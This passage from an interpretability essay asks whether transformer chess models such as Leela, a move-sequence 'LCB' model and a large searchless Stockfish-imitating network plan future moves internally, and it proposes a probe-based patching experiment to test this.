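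Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, but patching any single head had no measurable effect. Testing the LCB model's 144 heads one at a time could therefore miss any planning it does.

Whether a model prepares for later tokens also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's internal computation contains about later tokens before it writes the first. For text generated from an artificial grammar, this information was mainly about the next few tokens, while for path-finding problems the amount remained comparatively high for later tokens. Predicting a standard opening is probably more like the grammar task, and predicting a forced checkmate more like path-finding.

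### Why Leela's result may not carry over

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* found signs that Leela chooses its current move using the move it would play after the opponent's reply. The LCB model differs from Leela in at least three ways that are relevant to whether it also plans ahead.

Leela can use all 15 of its layers to work out moves, while the LCB model first has to reconstruct the position. In the similar network that Davis and colleagues studied, probes read the board best at layers 7 and 8. If the LCB model has reconstructed the position by that point, only four or five layers remain for anything that needs the whole board. However, it can also use the results from running all its layers on every earlier token.

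The training targets also differ, since Leela learned to match a search and the LCB model learned to predict players' moves. Good players calculate, so representing their follow-up could help the LCB model predict their move, but finding a line they would miss would not.

The direction of attention also differs. Leela's heads can carry information from the square of a later move to the square of the current move. In the LCB model, a later move has no token yet, so any representation of it must be in the vectors of moves already played.

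This allows one mechanism that is impossible in the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied. The LCB model might represent the rook's move while predicting the knight sacrifice, keep that representation in the vector at that token, and retrieve it after Black's reply. That would be pre-caching of a future move. It would count as look-ahead only if the representation had also helped the model predict the sacrifice.

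### Strong play with an unknown mechanism

Even very strong play would not show whether a network looks ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish 16 had estimated the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion examples. The network takes a position and one legal move as text and predicts Stockfish's estimate. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move, about 30 on average, and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

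The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. A version with 9 million parameters solved 88.9%.

Memorised positions cannot explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a large transformer can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation, but it could do so without searching. Stockfish did the calculation when it labelled the training data, and the network may have learned which features of a position tend to go with a high estimate. It may also calculate internally, and the ratings are compatible with either explanation.

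The puzzle score is also weaker evidence of planning ahead than it seems. A puzzle counts as solved only if the network plays every move correctly, but the network receives the new position after each of the opponent's replies, so it can complete a line of several moves by finding one good move at a time. The network also never has to compare the legal moves, because the program does that outside it.

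### Patching when squares are not tokens

The most direct test of the LCB model would be to repeat on it the patching experiment done on Leela, but that experiment relies on the square h4 having its own vector. Nobody has yet tried the design proposed below on a move-sequence model.

The experiment needs pairs of games instead of pairs of boards. Both games must have the same number of tokens and end with the same token, so that their vectors line up. Their final positions should differ in one detail that makes the follow-up fail while the first move still looks good. In the knight sacrifice, this could be a black bishop on d2, which can return to h6 and block the rook's check. Both games must reach their final positions through legal moves, so the bishop can't just be placed on d2.

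Replacing the whole vector at the last token would show by which layer the model has made its choice, but not whether a future move influenced it. To isolate the future move, a researcher would first train a probe for the destination of the player's next move, then swap only the part of the vector that the probe reads. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this part, $h$ is the vector from the first game and $\tilde h$ the one from the second, the edited vector is

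$$h' = h + U U^\top (\tilde h - h).$$

Everything outside those directions stays the same. If the model uses the rook's move to predict the sacrifice, the probability of the knight's source square should fall. The researcher would then supply the knight's move and Black's capture, and check whether the rook move has also become less likely.

The probe's directions may overlap with those that represent the current board, in which case the edit would also change where the model represents the bishop, so the researcher should first remove the board directions from $U$. To test whether the effect is specific to this follow-up, the researcher could also swap an equal number of random directions and, separately, the destination of another plausible move. Earlier tokens may also hold the information, so the edit might have to cover every token after the two games diverge.

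Finding suitable positions could be the hardest part. The LCB model imitates people and may rarely favour a sacrifice, so the newer network trained on 94 million games might be a better subject. The games would also need to run well past the first ten moves.

Repeating the edit after each layer would test Davis and Sukthankar's suggestion about the last five layers. If those layers use a future move to choose the current one, swapping the future move after layer 7 should still change the choice. If the swap works only in earlier layers, the model has already used the future move by the end of layer 7, and the last five layers must be doing something else.
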